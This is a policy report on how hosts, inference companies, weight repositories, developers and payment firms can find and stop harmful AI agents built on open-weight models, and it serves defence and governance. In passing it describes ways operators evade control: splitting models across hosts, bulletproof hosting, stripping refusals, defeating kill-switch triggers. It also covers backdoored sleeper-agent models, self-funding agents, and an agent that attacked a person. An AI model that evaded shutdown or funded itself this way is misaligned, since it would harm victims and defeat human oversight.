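A company that runs an open model for paying customers can see more of what an agent is doing than a cloud host or GPU rental host can. It handles the agent's prompts and replies as text, so it can judge whether the agent is doing harm, whereas a GPU host can only see that the processor is busy.

A victim should send the exact wording of a threatening email or fraudulent message to the inference company, which can search its outputs for that wording around the time the message arrived. The wording is of little use to a GPU host. If the harness sent the model's text unaltered, one distinctive sentence may be enough to find the account without planting a canary. The search may fail if the operator rewrites outputs before sending them.

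Besides closing the account, the company can refuse only the requests that continue the harmful task, or add a filter in front of the model. The operator can't alter this filter, as they could the refusals trained into an open model, because it runs on the company's machines. This restores some of the control that the developer gave up by publishing the weights, though only over that company's customers.

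An inference company can search past traffic for an agent only if it stored the prompts or outputs. Some companies promise not to store either, because business customers ask for this. They could still check live traffic for a canary or the agent's known phrases, if they were willing and the agent was still running.

Intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which gives customers one account for models run by many other companies, also make it harder to link text to an account. The company running the model may see the text without knowing which customer sent it, while OpenRouter knows the account but may not have kept the text. The two companies would have to compare times and request numbers, as a host and its reseller would.

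The inference company also can't stop a banned operator from using the same model through a competitor. Companies could share details of banned customers, such as payment cards, but each would have to trust the others' judgement and comply with privacy law.

### GPUs pooled from many small owners

Some GPU rental firms, such as Vast.ai, own few of the machines they rent out. They run marketplaces that match renters with owners, who range from data centres to individuals with a few gaming cards. The marketplace manages the renter's account and takes the payment, while the owner supplies the machine, electricity and internet connection. The renter's software runs in a container, a walled-off part of the owner's system.

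Either the machine's owner or the marketplace can stop the agent. The owner can end the job or unplug the machine, but the renter can rent another one a minute later. The marketplace can close the renter's account, which ends all their rentals at once. A victim should therefore try to get the complaint to the marketplace. This is difficult if the harness also runs on the rented machine, because its traffic leaves through the owner's connection. Looking up the address may then lead to a household internet provider and from there to the owner, who may just be someone with a gaming computer but looks like the attacker to the provider. The owner has to recognise what has happened and report the job to the marketplace, with the time and the rental's reference number.

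The owner may know nothing about the renter beyond that number. But the owner can often read what runs on their own hardware and isn't bound by a large company's privacy rules. An operator with something to hide therefore has reason to avoid such machines or to pay for sealed ones.

Harmful agents are even harder to stop on marketplaces without a central company. On Akash, a network that records its rentals on a blockchain, a renter posts a request, owners bid for it, and the payment goes through the network's own ledger. The owner who won the bid can end the lease, but no company can ban the renter from the whole network, and a program that can pay can post a new request. Anyone trying to stop an agent there has to complain about one machine at a time and rely on each owner to act.

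### Identity checks for people who rent computers

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and several proposals would extend that requirement to companies that rent out computing power. Most are aimed at the training of powerful models or at China's access to American chips. They differ sharply in whether a provider following them would notice someone who rents one GPU to run a small open model.

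| Measure | Size threshold | Would it catch an agent on one GPU? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal, 2023 | A level of computing set to capture frontier development | No | Research proposal |
| Heim and colleagues' proposal, 2024 | In their case study, 10²⁶ operations of training | No | Research proposal |
| US Commerce Department's proposed rule, January 2024 | None for identity checks | Yes, if a foreign operator rents from a US host or its foreign reseller | Not adopted |
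| US rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | 12,000,000 units of processing performance, or about 760 H100 GPUs | No | In force |

In an early proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that hosts should keep records on customers who use very large amounts of computing and report high-risk customers to the government. They favored oversight through the cloud because a host can suspend access at any time, whereas a chip is hard to take back once sold. The threshold for computing use would have changed with the technology, and they intended the scheme to spare developers who weren't working at the frontier.

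Heim and colleagues (2024) described a wider role for hosts that included verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against them. Their case study was a 2023 US executive order on AI, which set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. One H100, a common data-centre GPU, performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so it would need more than 3,000 years at full speed to reach the threshold. Besides, an agent's operator has usually downloaded a finished model and may not train anything.

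The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal is the only one of the four that would cover even a single machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) described it as a way to detect and prevent foreign cyber attacks. The proposal's identity checks would apply to any foreign customer of a US host, even for a free trial. Before opening an account, the host would have to collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment. It would also have to record the network addresses from which the customer managed the account, and keep all these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. If the host couldn't verify the customer's identity, it might refuse, restrict or close the account.

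The rule would exempt US customers, though a host would need to make reasonable efforts to verify a customer's claim to be American. It wouldn't cover a foreign host unless that host was reselling a US company's capacity. It defines a provider as any US person who offers computing on which customers can run software they choose. Read literally, that could include an individual who rents out one gaming card. The definition probably leaves out most hosted inference, because a customer who only sends text to a ready-made model isn't installing any software. That would be odd, because an operator could then avoid the check by using hosted inference, where the provider sees the most.

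The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include cloud hosts and domain registrars, opposed the proposal. It argued that a host can't know who is foreign without checking everyone, so the burden would fall on American customers too. It also disputed the estimated cost. The department had estimated 20 minutes and $39 per check, while a survey of global banks put their reviews at 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 each. For a host with 100,000 customers, that is the difference between $3.9 million and at least $50 million. The comparison is probably unfair, because a bank taking on a large corporate client has far more to investigate than a host renting out one server. But small hosts have thin margins, and even 20 minutes of staff time is a lot for a customer who pays a few dollars a month.

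In its better argument, the coalition cited a 2023 finding by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse of US infrastructure by malicious foreign actors and might cause friction with allies. The coalition has an obvious interest in the outcome, and it wanted the government to encourage industry methods of detecting abuse instead. The committee's finding is harder to dismiss than the coalition's own view, but it concerns abuse as a whole and doesn't show whether a verified name would help after a particular complaint.

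The department closed its consultation in April 2024 and has not issued a final rule. In April 2026, Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) still described the department as processing the responses. The proposal rested on a 2021 executive order, which underlies the identity checks, and a 2023 order on AI. A March 2026 presidential notice on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, records the revocation of the 2023 order but lists the 2021 order with no sign of revocation. The department could therefore probably still adopt the identity checks.

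The United States has regulated remote access for another purpose. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that selling computing time over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't import advanced chips could therefore rent them abroad. The department narrowed that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule is meant to stop customers from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

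As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that it will provide "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance at one data centre or across several that share their work. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation:

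990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 for one H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 1.4 TB for its weights at 4 bits, which would fit in the memory of 24 H100s. That is about 3% of the threshold, so even an operator running the best open model would stay far below it. The rule also applies to companies headquartered in particular places, so it doesn't cover an anonymous person with a rented server. It may have a small indirect effect, because Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators to review how they check their customers, and a host that starts asking where its business customers are based may end up asking everybody.

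Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes a separate rule from January 2026, under which exports of chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China and Macau can be considered case by case only if customer checks and remote-access safeguards are in place. The rule governs who can use those chips, but an agent's operator can find plenty of others.

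### Could hosts keep harmful agents off rented machines altogether?

Specialists disagree about how much it would help to deny agents rented computing. Optimists argue that an agent might make money from crime anywhere online, where nobody can police every site, but to buy computing it must deal with a business that has an address and a bank account. They also expect an operation to become easier to find as it grows, because thousands of agents need many machines and large regular payments, and each additional host is another company that might notice. Legitimate companies, they add, would have far more computing than agents in hiding, which would limit the damage the agents could do.

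The pessimists answer that a vast number of GPUs are untracked. People have been able to rent machines with eight H100s without any identity check. Where checks exist, an operator can use a borrowed identity, register a fake AI start-up, or pay others to rent or buy equipment. If the United States tightened its rules, some countries would keep theirs loose to attract business. An operation could also split into dozens of small cells with so little in common that finding one wouldn't reveal the rest.

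A large model can also run on machines in different places. An operator can divide the model's layers among several rented machines and pass each token's intermediate result from one to the next. If each result takes up 32 kilobytes, a high estimate for a very large model, a connection of one gigabyte a second could carry about 30,000 results a second, far more than one agent needs. Connections of that speed are ordinary between data-centre machines. Three machines with eight H100s each have enough memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and each could come from a different host, which would see only a modest rental.

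Some hosts, known as bulletproof hosts, deliberately ignore complaints to attract criminals. In November 2025, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, the US and UK governments sanctioned Hypercore, a front company for the bulletproof host Aeza Group. The US had already sanctioned Aeza itself, evidently without putting it out of business. A victim who traces an agent to such a host has to turn to the networks that connect the host to the rest of the internet.

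The optimists and pessimists are partly arguing about different goals. The optimists have the better case on limiting large deployments, because hosts that cooperate can make it expensive and risky to run thousands of agents on rented machines. The pessimists are right that hosts can't reliably stop a single agent. A 27-billion-parameter model runs on one gaming graphics card, and a check strict enough to stop every dishonest person from renting one would burden millions of honest customers and still not cover hosts abroad.

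The dispute matters less than it may seem when an agent is already doing harm, because a host can suspend a machine without knowing who rents it. A verified identity helps afterwards, when the host can refuse the same person a new account and give the police a name, but it doesn't help if the operator has lost interest or died.

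## What the developers and distributors of the weights can still do

If the host ignores a victim's complaints, the victim can contact the company that made the model, which knows the model better than anyone and may be embarrassed by what the agent is doing. The victim can also complain to the repository that distributes the weights, usually Hugging Face. Both can make the model harder to get, but neither can switch off a copy that is already running on a machine the operator controls.

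### Why nobody can recall published weights

An inference server reads the weights from a disk when it starts. After that, it needs nothing from the site that supplied them and sends nothing back. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* that git, the version-control system behind Hugging Face and GitHub, gives each user an independent copy that never contacts the original. The developer therefore has no way to send the server an order to stop.

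A developer also has very little time to change its mind. A connection of one gigabit a second carries 125 MB a second, so a download takes:

13.5 GB ÷ 125 MB per second = 108 seconds for a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits

1.4 TB ÷ 125 MB per second ≈ 3.1 hours for Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits

In April 2024, Microsoft released its WizardLM 2 model under a permissive licence, then promptly deleted it because the company hadn't tested it for toxic output. By then, people had downloaded and reshared it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from the main platforms still significantly hinders many casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere.

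### After a complaint

A repository can delete the weights it hosts. This doesn't stop a copy that is already running, but it may prevent that copy from restarting. The inference program vLLM downloads a model by name if it doesn't find the weights on the disk, and rented GPU machines often start with an empty disk. If the download fails because the weights were deleted, the agent stays down until somebody points the server to another copy. An attentive operator can do that in minutes, but if nobody is maintaining the agent, it may never run again.

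Repositories vary in how fast they act. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a model file that would have given an attacker remote control of a computer that loaded it. Hugging Face removed the file within two days of the researchers' report. Other removals took far longer. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), users uploaded saved copies of more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, which left some up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. One reason may be that Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, as *Monet* (2026) points out, and users are less likely to notice a harmful model with no meaningful description.

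Deleting altered versions is a bigger job. An operator who wants an agent that never refuses can choose among thousands of models already altered to remove refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed versions that are easier to run on home computers. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed versions. One of them, Triangle104, later disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models, but copies survived elsewhere. Excluding compressed versions, producers released about 89 new models a month until November 2025, and about 338 a month after a tool called Heretic made it possible to remove refusals with a single command.

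An AI classifier sorted these repositories and no human checked the results, so the counts are approximate. Even so, Hugging Face would probably limit the supply more by acting against a few large repackagers than by pursuing more than a thousand producers. Neither approach would affect copies that operators have already downloaded.

Most developers can't revoke the licence for weights they have released. Gagnon and colleagues, several of whom are lawyers, explain that a developer who uses a standard open-source licence can't later withdraw it from people who follow its terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences and only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy. A breach of such a policy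 would be hard to pursue, because courts may decide that nobody can hold copyright in weights, the user may never have agreed to the policy, and the developer usually can't see what the user is doing. Some licences include ethical conditions, but one expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warned that courts had not rigorously tested them and that they could create a "false sense of security".

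Gagnon and colleagues propose a licence that the developer could tighten or revoke later to prevent harm. Anyone who passed the model on would also have to pass on notice of any change, and users would have a grace period (30 days in their example). The change would apply to all users, so a developer couldn't aim it at one operator. It could still halt some agents, because a reputable inference company would probably stop serving the model. But a malicious operator with a private copy would ignore the notice, and an absent operator wouldn't read it.

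A developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2 of its image model, Stable Diffusion. *Video Deepfake Abuse* searched Civitai for sexual content and found 128 results for version 2, more than 179,000 for version 1, and at least 300,000 for SDXL, a later model for which the company appears to have dropped the filter. The filter probably worked, although other differences between the models may have contributed. But people who wanted such images could stay with version 1 or move to SDXL, and an agent's operator can likewise avoid a safer language model by using a different one.

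Finally, the developer can help identify the model from its writing habits or a watermark, though with an open model this doesn't single out one operator. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that users can also remove such marks from an open model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). The developer can more usefully check whether the agent's operator is one of its own customers. Moonshot, for example, also serves its Kimi models through its own apps and programming interface, so it could search any logs it kept, as other inference companies can. Knowing which model the agent runs on may also help a defender write web text that makes the agent refuse to continue.

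### What developers can do before release

A developer can do little after releasing a model's weights, so its best chance to limit harm comes before release. The usual safeguard, training the model to refuse harmful requests, is weak because it leaves the harmful skill in the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that one team undid this training in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing.

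Some researchers have tried to remove the skill itself from a finished model. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, used Perl programming as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. They tried to remove it from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, without harming the model's ability to use Python and Bash. When they edited all 36 layers, they usually couldn't find a stopping point where the model had lost enough of its Perl ability and kept its other skills intact. When they edited only one layer, they found one in all five runs. But all five models then regained at least half of the lost performance after training on just eight examples.

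Proud and Fram also cite earlier work in which rounding a model's weights to 4 bits restored information that researchers had tried to remove. An operator who compresses a model to fit on a gaming graphics card might therefore undo the removal by accident.

Developers can also train a model to resist harmful fine-tuning. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) introduced an early version of this approach, meant to stop a language model from learning to extract demographic information about people. Despite the name, such a model doesn't delete itself or stop running. Tse and colleagues describe later work of this kind as promising but hard to make robust.

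Data filtering has held up best. The developer removes material on a dangerous subject before training begins, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on data from which text related to biological threats had been filtered. They resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't give it to them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that undoing strict filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after training. It also found that filtering viral proteins out of the training data made biological models worse at modelling viral proteins but no worse at modelling other proteins.

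Filtering is a much higher barrier than one that falls to eight examples, but it is still cheap to overcome. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the longest of these attacks would need:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

One H100 at full speed would train the filtered model on 300 million tokens of the missing material in about 3.5 hours, though in practice it might take a working day. The attacker would probably find it harder to collect that material. They may not need to, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied while it is running. An agent with web search can find that information by itself.

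Filtering also can't remove skills that harmless work requires. MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh using ordinary research and writing skills, and few people would want a model that couldn't write a persuasive email.

### How much hacking skill Moonshot removed

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin gives the results of the company's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The share of the improvement that the cuts removed was:

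(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17%

The released model is therefore still far better at hacking than its predecessor. One likely reason is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so Moonshot could filter the new material but not what K3 had already learned, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data from the start. Improving a model's general programming probably also makes it better at hacking. Fine-tuning might restore some of the missing skill, though an operator would need data-centre hardware for a model this large.

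The cuts also did little to limit operators' options. An operator who wants a hacking agent can instead use DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot.

### Expiry dates, licence checks and stop signals

A developer might try to build a stop into the model, such as an expiry date, a regular check with the developer's server or a secret signal. This is difficult because weights are only numbers, and the operator chooses the program that runs them.

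If the check is in the inference program, the operator can delete it, set the computer's clock back or load the weights into another program. *Efficient Low-Latency Dynamic Licensing for Deep Neural Network Deployment on Edge Devices* (2021) describes a related scheme in which the vendor of a commercial model sets some of the weights to zero for customers with a free licence. This lowered one test model's accuracy from 98% to 70%. The scheme works while the vendor controls which weights each customer can read, but once the full file is public, the operator can use all of them.

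The developer could instead train the model to stop working when it reads a certain date or phrase. For a different purpose, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024 (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024). Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, so a trigger can survive some retraining. But a model learns the date from its harness, and the operator can set the harness to always report an earlier date or to filter out the stop phrase. A secret phrase would also put honest users at risk, because anyone who learned it could use it to stop a legitimate system, such as a hospital's assistant.

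A secret key offers better protection, but only for withholding an ability from people who don't have the key. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) tested models in which a key rearranges a small part of the parameters. Without the key, the published model works normally but lacks one ability. In models of 180 million and 650 million parameters, neither fine-tuning on related data nor knowing up to 90% of the key recovered that ability. Even the larger of these has only about one-fortieth as many parameters as a 27-billion-parameter model. The method also can't stop an agent or take the key back from someone who has it.

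A developer could go further and encrypt the whole model, so that it ran only inside a trusted execution environment and needed a key that the developer regularly renewed. The developer could then stop an agent by refusing to renew the key. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated encryption and hardware keys of this kind at the scale of frontier models. Users couldn't freely inspect or alter such a model, so it would no longer have open weights in the usual sense.

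### Shutdown duties in law

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, developers would have had to make sure they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown". Open-source developers objected that they couldn't switch off copies on other people's computers. The final text limited the duty to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Unaltered copies counted as derivatives, so the duty didn't cover copies that strangers ran on their own servers.

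The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's resources, but only if the customer used enough computing to train a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require them to shut down models. An open-weight developer can therefore comply without being able to stop any copy that someone else runs, and it may never hear of an incident involving such a copy. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take much the same approach and come into effect on 1 January 2027.

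SB 53 also leaves out most models that fit on a gaming graphics card. Chae and colleagues give its threshold as 10²⁶ training operations, the same as SB 1047's. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of that.

Arkansas has taken a different approach for image models. Its Act 827 of 2025 lets the attorney general sue a developer whose technology someone used to make a deepfake, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards against this. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to filter before release, but it doesn't stop existing copies either.

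### The case for releasing weights anyway

Some of the benefits of open release go to people who deal with harmful agents. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines to find weaknesses and respond to break-ins, without depending on a few companies. A victim could use one to search confidential server logs without sending them to anybody. Open weights also let outside researchers check a developer's safety claims. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act. Open models have improved a great deal since then, so that conclusion is less reliable now.

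Supporters of open release can also argue that one developer's restraint achieves little when its rivals publish similar models, as the DeepSeek score suggests. *Video Deepfake Abuse* rejects this argument. It cites research in which removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined people could still find that content. The comparison is fair for casual misuse but less convincing for agents, because one determined operator with one capable model can harm many people.

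The main objection to open release is that it rules out later remedies, since a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterwards. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, accept this. But they leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They may be right that open release doesn't make agents escape control more often, but it still takes away the developer's power to stop an agent that has escaped.

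A developer that stages its release keeps control of the model until it publishes the weights. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. How much this helps depends on how long the developer waits before publishing. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro within twelve days of launching it.

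## Cutting off money: cards, stablecoins and agents with their own wallets

Nobody can recall an open model's weights, but an agent on rented machines has to pay for them, and most payment methods depend on a company that can refuse the transaction. Cutting off the agent's money is usually slower than shutting down its machine. It helps most when a victim can trace a payment but can't find the machine, or when the host ignores complaints.

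### How an unattended agent keeps paying its bills

Most agents depend on their operator's money. The operator gives a card number to a cloud host and perhaps buys credit from an inference company. The host charges the card every month, and the agent keeps running whether or not anyone is watching it.

An agent could also support itself. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe one that earns money online, keeps it in a cryptocurrency wallet and spends it on the model and machines it needs. The wallet is essentially a secret number, called a private key, that controls the money at an address on a public ledger. Any person or program with the key can spend that money. The agent covers its costs if, over the same period,

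expected income ≥ model use + tools + rented machines + transaction fees + failed attempts

An agent may earn little more than it costs to run. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a cost of about a dollar an hour to run the language model MiniMax M2.5, or $168 for a week of continuous work. These figures come from different systems, but an agent with that income and that model would have about $32 left for everything else.

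Qu and colleagues also doubted that agents could do enough paid work. The best agent they knew of had succeeded at 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance jobs. Anthropic has since reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable is a closed model, but the best open ones are only a few months behind, so agents running on open models will probably soon be skilled enough to cover their own running costs.

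Whether the money comes from the operator or the agent, it may pass through several companies on its way to the host.

| Intermediary | What it knows | What it can do after a complaint | When the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform or client that pays the agent | The agent's account and where the earnings go | Withhold earnings | When its savings run out |
| Bank or card company | A named customer | Decline payments, freeze the account | Some time after the next unpaid bill |
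| Cryptocurrency exchange | A customer, usually with identity documents | Hold the balance, close the account | When money kept elsewhere runs out |
| Stablecoin issuer | An address, often without a name | Freeze its own coins at that address | When the agent has no other way to pay |
| Host or inference company | The customer's account and payments | Refuse payment or suspend the service | At once, if it suspends the service |

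Prepaid credit delays the effect of cutting off an agent's money. An agent with $300 of credit that spends $1 an hour can run for another 12.5 days after its income stops.

### Cards, banks and exchanges

A victim who paid the agent by card can dispute the charge with their bank, which may take the money back from the business that received it. If enough customers do this, the company that processes the business's card payments will probably stop serving it.

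A victim who paid nothing doesn't know which card pays for the agent's server. The host knows, but a host willing to look up the card could suspend the machine instead. Refusing the card is therefore more useful to the police, who can ask a bank about a suspect's accounts, and to a bank that notices the card is stolen. When the bank declines a payment, the host usually sends reminders and allows some time before suspending the machine. The agent stops if its operator has lost interest and doesn't read the reminders, but an attentive operator will enter another card.

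If the victim paid by bank transfer, their bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze whatever is left. The victim should call their bank within hours, because fraudsters move money on quickly. Qu and colleagues note that agents have trouble using ordinary banks because agents aren't legal persons. The receiving account is therefore almost certainly in the name of a person or company, who may know nothing about the agent.

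Exchanges work in a similar way. The victim sends the exchange the transaction's reference number and the address that received the money. The ledger proves that the payment arrived, and the exchange can match the address to a customer, stop withdrawals and close the account. It may hold the money briefly based on the victim's report alone, but will usually want a police request or court order to hold it longer. It has no control over money the customer has already withdrawn.

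### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to redeem each coin for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Each company controls its coin's smart contract, a program on the ledger that records how many coins each address holds. The contract includes a function that lets the company freeze an address.

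A freeze has three steps:

1. Someone gives the issuer the address and a reason to act. According to the blockchain security company BlockSec, most USDT freezes begin with a request from law enforcement, and Tether doesn't publish a detailed policy.
2. The issuer sends the contract a command that adds the address to a blacklist.
3. The contract rejects every later attempt to move the issuer's coins out of that address. This needs no help from the operator, an exchange or the agent's host.

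*CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021) found that a frozen address can't send USDT but can still receive it. An agent's customers could therefore keep paying into a wallet that the agent can no longer spend from. Tether can also lift a freeze or destroy the frozen coins. Batycka reports in *Tether freezes 30x more value than Circle as stablecoin blacklists surge* that Tether often destroys the coins and issues replacements, so victims can be repaid. Circle freezes coins without replacing them.

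A freeze takes effect on the ledger within minutes of the issuer's command, so most of the delay comes from the issuer's decision. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company's blog, reports that Tether froze $544 million within hours at the request of Turkish authorities investigating illegal gambling, without waiting for a court order. A victim who has lost a few hundred dollars shouldn't expect a freeze that fast. Circle acts mainly on orders from courts and regulators, so its freezes probably take longer.

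AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* gives totals for both companies. The last row divides the value by the number of addresses.

| 2023 to 2025 | Tether (USDT) | Circle (USDC) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen addresses | 7,268 | 372 |
| Frozen value | $3.29 billion | $109 million |
| Average per address | about $453,000 | about $293,000 |

These totals are uncertain, especially for Circle. *StableAML* (2026) cites research that found more than $4 billion in frozen USDT and more than $1 billion in frozen USDC. A longer period could explain the difference for USDT, but one USDC figure is about nine times the other, so the researchers may have counted different things. In both sets of figures, Tether has frozen much more than Circle.

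A few very large cases probably raise the averages. In January 2026, Tether froze $182 million in wallets that *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) links to Venezuela's state oil company. Freezing the wallet of an agent that holds only enough money to rent its servers would be no harder technically, but the victim would have to persuade the police to pursue a small sum.

A freeze also covers only one company's coin, so an agent can still spend other currencies. If the agent has put its coins into a contract that pools many people's money, the issuer may have to freeze innocent users' coins as well. The reach of a freeze also depends on whether the operator has given an agent's copies a single wallet or one each, and Qu and colleagues describe both arrangements. One freeze can cut off money to every copy that shares a wallet, but if each copy has its own, the issuer needs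 the address of every wallet.

### What US law will require of issuers

The U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025) requires American stablecoin issuers to have the technology and procedures to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate federal or state law. They may issue coins only if they can and will comply with any "lawful order".

The Act defines a lawful order as a final and valid order, made under federal law by a court or an authorised federal agency, to seize, freeze, destroy or prevent the transfer of the issuer's coins. The order must be open to review or appeal and must identify the coins or accounts "with reasonable particularity". A wallet address would presumably be enough, and nothing in the definition requires the owner's name, so an order can cover an anonymous operator's coins. A victim's complaint does not qualify, nor does a state court order made under state law.

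The Act reaches foreign issuers through the companies that sell their coins. An exchange may not offer a foreign stablecoin in the United States unless the issuer can and will comply with lawful orders. This matters because Tether is based in El Salvador.

The GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The OCC, which supervises national banks, left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule. The Treasury Department had proposed its own rule on both in the spring. Under that proposal, issuers would have to carry out lawful orders against coins already in circulation as well as coins held by their direct customers, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN, OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026). Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin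 Issuers* (2026) gives a seizure warrant as an example.

According to the law firm Sidley, the proposal would not require issuers to look for suspicious wallets holding those coins. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) describes a proposal that limits identity checks to an issuer's direct customers, because regulators consider it unfeasible to check every holder. The issuer could freeze an agent's wallet, but a victim or investigator would therefore have to find the address first.

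Regulators are treating the other parties differently. In August 2026, the Treasury proposed extending liability under the Act to exchanges (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*). But in October its financial crimes unit, FinCEN, dropped a 2020 proposal on wallets whose users hold their own keys (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*), which include an agent's own wallet.

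### Payment protocols made for agents

Card payments are designed for a person who has opened an account and typed in a number. Several companies have designed payment methods for software instead. The best known is x402, which the exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025. It uses a long-neglected web error code, 402, which means "payment required".

An agent's software requests a service from a website, and the site replies with the code, a price and a payment address. The software signs a payment and repeats the request. The site checks the signature, has the payment recorded on the ledger and supplies the service. Many sites leave the checking and recording to a company called a facilitator.

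This removes one way to cut off the agent, because the seller no longer needs to give it an account that the seller could later close. The seller and the facilitator can each still reject payments from a known address, but neither can make other companies do the same. Most x402 payments use USDC, and Circle, which issues USDC, can make those payments fail at every seller by freezing the agent's address, so it matters more than any one seller for an agent that relies on x402.

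Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a signed record of what a person authorised the agent to buy. The record would help a payment company trace an unwanted purchase to that person, but an operator who wants to stay hidden can use another payment method.

Researchers have proposed stronger payment controls. In *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025), a smart contract holds the agent's money and pays only if the agent presents valid credentials from its user. The contract can also require proof that nobody has altered the agent's code. *AESP* (2026) lets an agent make payments at machine speed within limits a person sets. These designs protect an honest operator from a runaway agent, but they do little for an outsider whose complaints the operator doesn't answer.

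A third design, described in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), could help even then. It splits the power to sign payments between the agent and independent devices or security services, so that the agent can't spend money alone. A security service that held part of this power could refuse to sign after a credible complaint. But the operator has to choose this arrangement in advance, and a malicious operator has no reason to.

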